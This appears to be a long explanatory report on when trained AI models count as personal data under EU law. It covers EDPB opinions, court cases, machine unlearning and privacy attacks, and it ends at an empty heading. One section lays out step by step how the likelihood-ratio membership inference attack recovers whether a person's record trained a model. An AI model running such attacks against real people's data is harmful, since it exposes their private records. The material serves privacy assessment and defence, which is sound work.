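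After a leak, the GDPR's security duty gives the firm reason to change the model or delete data at once. But Article 73 of the AI Act forbids an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless the provider has first informed the authorities. The Commission's examples of such alterations include overwriting training data and modifying log files. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, so the firm can avoid most of this conflict by alerting the authority immediately and preserving a secure copy before the repair.

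The GDPR's breach-notification rules may also change. The Commission's data omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a notice only for breaches likely to cause a high risk.

### When the developer trained the model unlawfully

A bank can inherit a legal problem from the way the firm made the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) considers what happens if a developer had no valid legal basis for training. It leaves aside other infringements, such as a failure to inform people, and describes three scenarios:

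- The developer deploys its own model, which retains personal data. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can no longer use them. Otherwise, the effect of the original infringement depends on the case, including whether training and deployment have separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for the deployment, the infringement counts in the balancing of interests.
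- Another controller acquires and deploys a model that retains personal data. Each controller is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. The authority also considers whether the new controller made an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model.
- The developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. If running the model demonstrably involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. It still applies to the applicants' data that the bank enters, but the original infringement should not make that processing unlawful. Merely asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough.

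The bank's position therefore depends on whether the credit scorer retains information about the past borrowers, which the Opinion assesses by a separate test.

If it does, the bank must check the model's origins, but the EDPB sets no fixed standard for this check. The bank should consider where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The authorities may expect a more detailed check where deployment puts the people in the training data at greater risk. A bank that buys a model after a published decision against its developer clearly cannot claim ignorance, but how deeply it must investigate a supplier with a clean record is much less clear.

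The declaration of conformity must state that the system complies with EU data protection law, but it gives only limited reassurance because the provider makes that statement about its own product. The EDPB allows authorities to take the declaration into account without treating it as conclusive.

The bank has a practical reason to check, because it could lose the system through its supplier's fault. An authority can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used records. If erasing only those records is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole data set or even the model. Such an order must be proportionate, so the authority may consider the seriousness of the infringement, the cost and feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would solve the problem. National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to Italy's data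 protection code, which bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

The anonymisation scenario may weaken the incentive to train lawfully, because customers can keep using a model whose developer broke the law. Authorities can still penalise the original training, so the deterrent depends largely on how often they do.

### What the bank can demand from its supplier

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use with a high-risk system. They must cover its intended purpose, its tested accuracy and security, foreseeable risks, planned changes, human oversight and how to collect and interpret the logs. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and give relevant information about the training data. If the bank has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, it must use this information in it.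 Article 13 does not entitle a deployer to the full technical documentation, which the firm keeps for the authorities.

The instructions can tell the bank how well the scorer works for young applicants, for instance, but they leave several questions under the GDPR open:

- Which lenders supplied the records, and for what purpose had they collected them?
- On what legal basis did the firm train the model, and did it inform the borrowers?
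- Does the model retain personal data, and how did the firm test this?
- Has an authority or court found an infringement?

The reference to relevant information about training data might cover the source of the records, but the firm could read it as covering only their statistical properties. The bank should therefore ask where the records came from before signing, and require the firm to report any later proceedings. The firm may withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but if the model retains personal data, a bank that accepts this will find it harder to show that it made an appropriate check.

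The gap widens as more companies take part. Many AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision, run on another company's general-purpose model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes clearly separated roles, and that agents worsen the existing inequality of information between model providers, system providers and deployers. The Act's assumption fits a credit scorer built by one developer and used by one bank much better, but even there the bank depends on its supplier for the history of the data.

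Until Article 13 applies to credit-scoring systems in December 2027, a bank that buys one has to obtain even basic information about its accuracy and risks by contract.

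## When does a trained model itself count as personal data?

After training, the software firm could delete every borrower's record and still have a working credit scorer, and its parameters would contain no names. Whether the GDPR covers the model depends on what someone could still learn about the borrowers from it. Models sometimes retain particular training examples (memorisation), and attackers can exploit this. In a membership inference attack, they test whether a given person's record was in the training data. In a model inversion attack, they use the model to infer facts about the people in that data.

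Whether a trained model counts as personal data depends heavily on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour credit scorer compares each applicant with the most similar past borrowers, so it has to keep their records, and anyone who has the model also has the records. A formula with twenty weights fitted to a million loans can hold hardly any information about one person. The difficult cases fall between these two, particularly neural networks with very many parameters.

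Lawyers had usually treated trained models as intellectual property when *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) opened the legal argument. The paper used security research on model inversion and membership inference attacks to argue that training is not a one-way process, and that the law could therefore class some models as personal data. Ireland's data protection authority cited the paper in September 2024, when it asked the EDPB for a common position because the national authorities did not have one.

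### The Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case whether it is.

An authority can begin with the model's purpose. If a developer designed the model to give out information about people in the training data, the model is not anonymous. The Board's example is a voice model that a developer has tuned on one person's recordings so that it can imitate them. A credit scorer has a different purpose, which is to make predictions about new applicants, so the authority has to go further and consider two likelihoods:

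- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, even if only as a probable guess;
- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Direct extraction mostly requires the model's parameters. The bank has these if it runs the scorer on its own servers, but it can only send queries if it uses the hosted version. The firm must consider direct access in either case, because an employee or a thief could obtain the parameter file.

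The authority judges each likelihood by considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It looks at the training data and method, the setting in which the developer releases the model, any additional information an attacker could get, the cost and time needed to get it, and the available technology. It may therefore expect tougher tests of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can access. The Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

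A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to prove it. The Board's list of useful evidence is not exhaustive, but a firm would be unwise to have none of the following:

- how it chose its data sources, what personal data it filtered out or pseudonymised, and why it did not do more;
- what it did during training to keep the model from fitting individual examples too closely, such as differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that one person's record can change the result only slightly;
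- the threat model, meaning its assumptions about who might attack and how, together with any audits and code reviews;
- reports of tests against known attacks, showing who ran them, when, how and with what results;
- the ratio of training data to parameters, and an analysis of its effect;
- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and the advice of the data protection officer;
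- what it told deployers about the remaining risks.

Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attack the firm tried. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the firm's measures worked, it can find a breach of the accountability principle, even if the model is harmless.

### Hamburg's objection

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), arguing that large language models store no personal data. Before training, a program cuts text into short fragments called tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how often fragments follow one another in a given context. According to the authority, an IP address or a vehicle identification number points to a particular person, but the fragments and the numerical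 relations between them do not.

The authority also doubted that reproducing training text proves storage, since a model may produce a true statement by coincidence. A deliberate attack takes expertise and time, and verifying the result requires a copy of the training data. The authority thought this effort might be disproportionate and possibly illegal. On this view, a company may deploy a language model even if its developer trained it unlawfully, and people can request access to or erasure of data in a chatbot's input and output, but not in the model.

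The argument from tokens is the weaker of the two, because the legal question is whether anyone can recover the information, however the model encodes it. In the Board's view, information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. If a model reliably completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her real address, it makes little difference that no single parameter contains the address. Hamburg's authority pointed out that no key can restore the whole training set, but recovering one person's data is enough under the Board's test. The argument also hardly applies to a credit-scoring model, which learns from columns of income and arrears.

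The argument from effort is better, because it uses the same legal standard as the Board, but it has become less convincing. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers had already recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, and many training texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo at relatively low cost. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) observe that most documented re-identification techniques need only ordinary hardware, and expect AI agents to reduce the time and cost further. Hamburg's point about verification still has some force, because an attacker who cannot tell a real address from an invented one has learned little, though checking may take only a public directory.

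Other authorities are divided. In 2023, Denmark's authority had taken a view similar to Hamburg's, comparing a model with a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. The authority in Baden-Württemberg accepted in October 2024 that numbers that encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. France's CNIL, which distinguishes anonymous models from those that may have memorised personal data, takes a position close to the Board's. The law firm VISCHER (2024) rejected Hamburg's conclusion. It also rejected the idea that data protection law always covers a language model, partly because many people have such models on their devices without knowing it. The Board's approach avoids both extremes but leaves developers uncertain, because they learn whether their assessment was right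 only when an authority examines it.

### Whose ability to identify people counts?

One company may be able to find people's data in a model while another cannot. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar difference between two holders of the same data in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), Case C-413/23 P. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing company Deloitte. Several of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

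The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient if pseudonymisation really prevents that recipient from identifying people. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, Chiara (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal for one body and not for another. The digital rights network EDRi instead stresses, in *When data relate to us*, that pseudonymisation does not take data out of the GDPR and that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's finding that identifiability can differ between holders.

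The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does, and it did not involve a model. By the same reasoning, the credit scorer in the example could be personal data for the firm, which has the borrowers' records to compare it with, and anonymous for the bank. That result is not certain, because the bank has detailed files on its own customers, some of whom may have borrowed from the lenders that sold their records to the firm. The bank could use those files to test which customers were in the training data.

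A lender that removes names before selling its records may leave the firm unable to identify anyone. Under the Court's reasoning, if the lender could identify its borrowers when it collected their data, it still had to tell them who would receive it.

Publishing a model is riskier than licensing it to one bank. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB concludes that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who could identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the recipient, and indirectly for the holder too. A developer that puts its model's parameters online therefore has to consider the most capable people likely to download them. A cloud company that hosts the model on the firm's behalf cannot rely on its own inability to identify anyone, because the model's status for the firm also applies to the cloud company. Prohibiting attacks on the model in the bank's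 licence would not be enough either, because the EDPB accepts contract terms only as a complement to technical measures.

The Commission's data omnibus proposal could change when a model counts as personal data. EDRi warns that it would make the definition of personal data depend on a controller's own technical ability to identify people, so that a company could escape the GDPR by claiming it cannot identify anyone.

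### The draft anonymisation guidelines

The Board's guidelines update an opinion on anonymisation from 2014, on which Opinion 28/2024 had still relied. The EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026, so they may still change. They set three criteria, and data that meet all of them are anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual.
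- No Linkage: nobody can match the data with information about the same individual from elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

If data fail a criterion, the holder must investigate further, but the data are not automatically personal. A controller may make the assessment for each relevant holder or use a simpler, stricter version that ignores differences between holders.

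Most models contain no separate records, so the inference criterion matters most for them. The Board mentions models explicitly because someone can prompt them with known facts to get new facts about a particular person. An inference is specific if it relates to one identifiable individual. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person, depend on the data in question, and go beyond what anyone could infer from general knowledge or the population at large.

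The Board proposes a comparison to test whether a conclusion depends on someone's data. Suppose a firm trains one model on all its borrowers' records and another on the same records without those of one borrower, Anna. If somebody can infer equally well from both models that Anna missed payments, the inference comes from people who resemble her. If only the first model allows the inference, that model relates to Anna.

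In one of the Board's examples, a bank finds from historical loan data that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but the loan data are not, because the applicant was never in them. By the same reasoning, the credit scorer does not contain data about everyone it can score.

Training a second model takes little compute for a credit scorer but a lot for a large language model, and training one for each person is infeasible. The Board therefore also allows a holder to trace how somebody drew the inference or, if neither method is possible, to show that general knowledge would have been enough to draw it. Storage limitation encourages a firm to delete the borrowers' records promptly, but it can't make the comparison without them, so it should run the comparison first and keep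 the results.

Under the draft, a re-identification technique also counts as successful even if it works against only one person, and a data set that mixes personal and anonymous data falls under the GDPR as a whole unless the holder treats the parts separately. Nobody can divide a neural network's parameters by borrower, so one exposed borrower, perhaps someone with unusually large debts, could bring the whole model under the GDPR. An anonymous model becomes personal data again if a new attack or a leak of other data makes identification likely, so the Board recommends periodic checks.

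### If the credit scorer is personal data

If tests show that the scoring model reveals some borrowers' data, the firm is processing personal data by storing the model file, even if nobody uses it. The firm therefore needs a legal basis for storing the file and must keep it adequately secure.

A borrower can ask the firm for access to her data. The firm can copy her training record if it still has it, but it cannot look her up in the model's parameters. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot identify the person need not grant most such requests, unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. She could therefore send her loan history and ask the firm to test the model for it. The firm could only estimate the probability that the model had retained something about her. Correction is just as difficult, because fixing an error in the training record does not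 change what the model learned from it.

Selling the model becomes a disclosure of personal data, so the firm and the bank each need a legal basis for it, separate from the bank's basis for scoring applicants. If the buyer is outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply. Where the bank relies on legitimate interests, it can point to technical limits that keep its staff from extracting borrowers' data.

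Erasure is harder. Under Article 17, people can demand it in certain cases, such as when the controller no longer needs their data or has processed them unlawfully. Brännvall and colleagues explain that deleting a record from the training set doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer retrains it, which they consider infeasible for a single data point. That is true of the largest models, but a firm can probably retrain a credit scorer on a few columns of loan data in hours. However, it needs everyone else's records to do so, and may already have deleted them. It must also tell the bank about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and the bank has to replace its copy of the model.

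### Can machine unlearning satisfy the request?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a standard definition. Training on the data D produces a model M. The developer wants to forget some records, D_f, and keep the rest, D_r. An unlearning method turns M into a new model, which should resemble the one that training on D_r alone would have produced. Since training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. For every set B of possible models:

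P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in B) + δ

The same must hold if the two models are swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact, and nobody could tell the resulting model from one never trained on the records. Otherwise it is approximate. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, for instance, no outcome is more than about 11% more likely in one case than in the other.

Retraining from scratch achieves exact unlearning. A developer can also split the data, train a separate submodel on each part and combine their outputs, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one submodel. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters, which is faster but hard to verify. Marino and colleagues explain that nobody can feasibly measure the two probabilities for a large model, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as the model's accuracy or its resistance to membership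 inference. Removing some people's records may also expose others who were better hidden before, and unlearning a person's data too aggressively may reveal that it had been in the training data.

The GDPR requires erasure without specifying a technique. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board mentions unlearning only as a safeguard that can support a claim of legitimate interests, and does not decide whether it satisfies Article 17. However, the Board's anonymity test suggests that the changed model would no longer hold personal data about Anna if nobody could recover her data from it by reasonably likely means. Retraining without her record is the safest way to achieve this. An approximate method might be enough, but the firm would need test results for Anna herself, since a good average result could hide a failure in her case. A filter on the model's output would not be enough if the bank has the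 parameters, because the filter leaves them unchanged.

Brännvall and colleagues prefer to prevent the problem during training. They identify the training examples most exposed to membership inference and protect them by adding noise and changing their weight. They would treat an example as forgotten if no test for its presence does better than guessing. On a standard set of 60,000 small images, their method cut the measured risk at least tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. It doesn't guarantee protection, and loan records may behave differently from images. Still, a firm that expects erasure requests has good reason to build in this kind of protection, which costs less than repairing each model afterwards.

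### Is an unused ability to leak already a legal problem?

A developer might reply that a model has disclosed nothing if it could reveal Anna's data but never has. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) set out this argument in *Beyond Disclosure* without adopting it. On this view, memorisation resembles keeping data in a system that nobody has yet breached, so the developer's duty is to reduce the risk of extraction.

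The argument is right about disclosure but does not exempt the developer from the GDPR. Processing includes storage as well as disclosure, so a bank has duties even for a locked archive that nobody opens. Identifiability also depends on what could happen, so an authority can treat a model as personal data before any leak. The developer has a better defence if it can prove that extraction is too unlikely to matter, because the model is then anonymous under the Board's test.

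Whether a leak has happened does matter for other rules. A firm that finds a weakness in its own tests would not normally have to report a breach under the GDPR, because no security failure has yet affected anyone's data. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation only if they have suffered damage, which need not be financial. Anna would have a much stronger claim if somebody had extracted her missed payments than if a test showed only that somebody could.

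KC and colleagues take a middle position. They regard memorisation as processing that needs a legal justification, and think the harm grows when information becomes accessible, is inferred, or is used outside its original context. In their main example, a cancer survivor confides in a chatbot with a memory feature. When the chatbot later helps with an insurance questionnaire, it drafts answers that mention regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk, although nobody has told the insurer about the diagnosis. The example shows that harm does not require a verbatim leak. It is weaker evidence about trained models, because a memory feature keeps users' information where the operator can find and delete it. KC and colleagues also do not specify how likely extraction must be before the duties begin, whereas the Board at least attempts to in its test.

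## How is the leakage of personal data measured, and what have tests found?

Under the European Data Protection Board's test, the credit scorer is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to get a past borrower's data out of it. The firm can gather evidence by attacking its own model and counting how often the attack works. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, attacked models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and their tests included hospital discharge records. Researchers have since developed several kinds of attack, which differ in the access they need and the harm they can do.

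### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a success reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A person's record and the model's output for it | The person was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Part of the record and the model's output | A missing fact, such as late payments |
| Reconstruction | Usually the parameters, or the updates that computers exchange during training | Whole training records, or close copies |
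| Extraction | Prompts to a model that generates text or images | Training text or images, perhaps about a stranger |

Testers call an attack black-box if the attacker sees only the model's output, and white-box if the attacker has the parameters.

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest versions, an attacker who has the loan record of Anna, a past borrower, would take these steps:

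1. Train many "shadow models" on similar loan data, half of them with Anna's record and half without it.
2. Note the probability q that each shadow model gives to what Anna actually did, for example miss payments, and convert it to log(q/(1−q)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that had her record and another to those that did not.
4. Query the firm's model and compare the heights of the two curves at its answer.

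If the curve for models trained with Anna's record is much higher at that point, she was probably in the training data. How much this matters depends on what the people in the data have in common. For the credit scorer, her presence in the data reveals that she once borrowed from one of the lenders. If the firm had trained only on people who defaulted, it would reveal that she defaulted. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* notes that Shokri's hospital data covered patients with all kinds of conditions, so a successful attack would show only that someone had been to hospital.

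Attribute inference can use the same membership test. An attacker who lacks one column of Anna's record runs the test with each possible value and keeps the one that scores highest. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, explains why this does not easily extend to whole records. A loan record with ten columns and 100 possible values in each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test, while someone who already knows nine of the columns needs only 100 tests.

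Other reconstruction attacks try to recover training data from the updates that computers exchange in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. Extraction applies to generative models, where an attacker might enter the beginning of a document and see whether the model continues with the original text. It is not a concern for the credit scorer, which outputs only a number. Extraction can also reproduce copyrighted works, which other law covers.

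### Why average accuracy misleads

A membership attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

Suppose a tester has the records of 1,000 people from the training data ("members") and 1,000 people who were not in it. A narrow attack finds 5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 50 members and one non-member. About 98% of its flags are correct, but its accuracy over all 2,000 people is 52% because it misses 950 members. A broad attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has an accuracy of 60%, but four in ten of its flags are wrong. The broad attack scores higher on accuracy, although the narrow one identifies 50 members with near certainty. Testers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, often 0.1%.

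Many studies also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it can also hide a small group of very exposed people.

The usefulness of a flag also depends on whom the attacker tests. If the same 1,000 members are in a list with 99,000 non-members, the narrow attack still finds 50 members but also flags 99 non-members, so only about a third of its flags are right. The general formula is:

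precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of members among the people tested, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) recalculated published results with p at 10%. On shoppers' records, LiRA's precision was 82%, down from 97.6% with equal numbers of members and non-members.

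The right value of p depends on whom the attacker tests and what the attacker already knows. A stranger who tests a whole city's residents against the credit scorer starts with a low p. A debt collector who already knows that Anna borrowed from one of the lenders starts with a much higher p, and can be much more confident that the same flag is correct. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) therefore recommends reporting precision at several ratios of members to non-members, from 1:2 to 1:50.

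### Differential privacy

Instead of measuring leakage afterwards, a developer can limit it during training. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible models:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, the developer caps each record's influence on every update to the model and adds random noise.

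The definition limits every membership attack. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag Anna. The probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate if her record is in the data, and its false-positive rate if it is not. If δ is zero, the true-positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε at 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members. On the list of 100,000 people, the attacker would correctly flag fewer than three members and wrongly flag about a hundred other people.

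With ε at 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formula sets no limit at that false-positive rate. An assessor therefore needs the value of ε, because the label "differentially private" guarantees little without it. Brännvall and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, taking the logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate as a lower bound on ε. For the narrow attack, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm about 3.9. If the test was large enough to rule out chance, a firm whose model allowed that attack could not truthfully claim an ε of 1.

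The noise reduces accuracy because it hides real patterns as well as individual records. Domingo-Ferrer warns of double-digit drops in accuracy at meaningful privacy levels. A ten-point drop would mean 100 more misclassified applicants in every 1,000. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Georg Kaissis as saying that the modifications do not affect the model's calculations. Neither statement holds for every model, since the loss of accuracy depends on the privacy level, the method and the number of records.

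For tables of personal records, protecting privacy may be coming to require less loss of accuracy. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model, PrivTab, on millions of simulated tables. Given a real table, PrivTab computes a noisy summary and bases all its predictions on that summary. On 33 data sets, it predicted better than two conventional private methods at moderate and strong privacy levels, but a private neural network caught up at weak levels. PrivTab's lead over that network was largest on small data sets, which suggests that conventional private training loses the most accuracy when there are few records. The paper states privacy levels with a related parameter, μ. At a moderate level of μ = 0.4, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate can identify at most about 0.36% of members.

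Cheaper measures protect less well. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2025) shows mathematically that attacks can be very successful against a model that fits its training data too closely, and that grouping continuous values into categories may limit them. The firm could, for instance, replace exact incomes with income bands.

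### Results on records about people

Alrawajfeh and colleagues also attacked two existing models for tabular data, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2. These models aren't retrained for each task. They predict new cases from a table of known cases that the user supplies. The researchers ran LiRA on clinical records from a maternal health data set, using only the models' predictions, and calculated the attack's accuracy for each record separately. For the most exposed record, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was close to 100%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's accuracy against PrivTab stayed much closer to 50%.

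Reporting the worst of many records inflates the figure somewhat by chance, but chance cannot explain a figure near 100%. The result matters to a lender using such a model to score applicants, because the table of past borrowers must remain available whenever the model makes a prediction. A scorer with a few fixed weights may leak much less. Returning only a decision, without probabilities, does not fully prevent leakage. *TabPATE* (2026) found that models of this kind leaked data both when attackers saw probabilities and when they saw only labels, although more capable attackers did better.

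The main evidence on medical models comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). According to Nature Asia (2026), the study used seven large data sets, including medical images, electrocardiograms and health records. The researchers measured how well membership inference worked against individual patients, and for the most exposed patients it was almost free of error. The number of patients at high risk rose substantially with the size of the model. Patients from underrepresented groups were also more exposed, whether grouped by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Knolle and colleagues conclude that average figures can severely underestimate the risk to an individual. They leave open whether other attacks show the same pattern.

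A model's memory of a patient can also do harm without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) builds on the *Nature* study and reports that training on a patient's old records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed, which could lead to a misdiagnosis. If credit models behave the same way, the score on Anna's next loan application could partly reflect her old record instead of her present finances.

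Foundation models for health records, which a developer trains on many patients' data and others adapt to new tasks, have leaked less in tests. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*) tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's sequence of medical codes. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a hospital data set available to researchers, so the testers knew whose records were in the training data. They gave the model the start of a patient's record, with no code for a sensitive condition, and counted the model as predicting the condition if it appeared in more than 30% of the generated continuations. The table shows how many of these predictions were right.

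| Information in the prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | None predicted | None predicted | None predicted |
| First 10 codes | 6 of 17 | 49 of 105 | 8 of 9 |
| First 20 codes | 8 of 18 | 41 of 69 | 11 of 15 |
| First 50 codes | 23 of 56 | 162 of 281 | 202 of 280 |

An attacker who knew only a patient's age learned nothing, and one who had 50 codes learned only about 11% of the mental health diagnoses. Many correct predictions may come from medical knowledge. For one patient, a very low count of CD8 immune cells led the model to predict HIV, as a doctor might. A more worrying case was a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations without any obvious clue.

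To distinguish memory from general knowledge, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age in the prompt. In the two cases they illustrate, the prediction stayed similar for neighbouring ages, which suggests that the model had learned general patterns. Comparing the model with one retrained without the patient's data, as the European Data Protection Board proposes in its draft guidelines, would give stronger evidence. A membership test on 10,000 records found no statistically significant difference between records that were in the training data and records that were not. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a model that answers clinical questions.

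### Results on large language models

Running LiRA on a language model takes a lot of computing power because each shadow model is itself a language model. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to one billion parameters, on web text. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when they matched the amount of text to the model's size and trained on it once, as is common in large training runs. It reached 0.753 for a model trained once on about a million texts, far fewer than its size called for. Repeated training on the same data also made models more vulnerable, and one model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

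Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data. But half of all the texts tested were in the training data. If only one in ten had been, about 22% of the flags at the same threshold would have been correct. The researchers also tried to extract the 713 texts. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so a text that is vulnerable to membership inference is not necessarily vulnerable to extraction.

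These models are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the figures do not apply directly to them. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that language models are far more vulnerable to membership inference after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller data set, than after pretraining alone. A bank that fine-tunes a language model on its customers' letters should therefore test the fine-tuned model instead of relying on studies of pretraining.

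Some high scores in earlier studies came from faulty comparisons. Researchers often don't know what a commercial model trained on, so they use texts from before its training cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) argues that an attack can then succeed by detecting differences in topic or period instead of memorisation. Similarly, if all the non-members in a credit dataset applied for loans after a rise in interest rates, an attack might only be recognising the higher rates.

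### LeakPro: from a score to a judgement of harm

Most of these tests require specialist skills. LeakPro is a free, open-source tool that makes published attacks available to other users. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 1* describes the first project, which the country's national centre for applied AI ran from December 2023 to December 2025 with partners including the drug company AstraZeneca and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. Sweden's data protection authority was in its legal reference group. The tool tests leakage in three settings:

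- Trained models: it runs membership inference and reconstruction attacks, either with the parameters or with query access only. It handles tables, images and text.
- Federated learning: the attacker is one of the participants or the central server.
- Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a program generates from real ones: it checks, for example, whether someone could single out a real person or link the artificial records to one.

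AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2*, a follow-up project with a budget of 28 million Swedish kronor, runs until November 2027. It adds generative models and aims to link attack results to the harm people would suffer, so that data protection impact assessments rest on evidence. The project manager, Fazeleh Hoseini, explains in AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026) that the probability of a successful attack does not measure how serious the consequences would be. An assessor also needs to know whether the leak would expose one data point or an entire database, whether the people affected are vulnerable, and how the risk relates to the GDPR and the AI Act.

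The harm component is still in development, and its goal of an objective assessment is ambitious. A tool can measure how often an attack reveals missed payments, but somebody still has to judge how much worse this is for Anna than the disclosure of a loan she repaid on time, and justify that judgement.

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) rates each possible leak by how much an attacker must already know about the person and how sensitive or identifying the revealed information is. In one of its hypothetical cases, anyone who enters a general prompt into a brain-scan generator could receive a near copy of a real patient's scan. In another, someone who holds a patient's tissue slide could work out that the patient was in a breast cancer study. Leaks that require no prior knowledge call for broader tests and tighter access controls.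 For the credit scorer, only someone who already had most of Anna's record could infer her missed payments, which excludes most strangers but not a former partner or another lender. The paper notes that the AI Act sets no thresholds for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference, so the software firm must decide what level of leakage is acceptable.

### Do regulators overrate these attacks?

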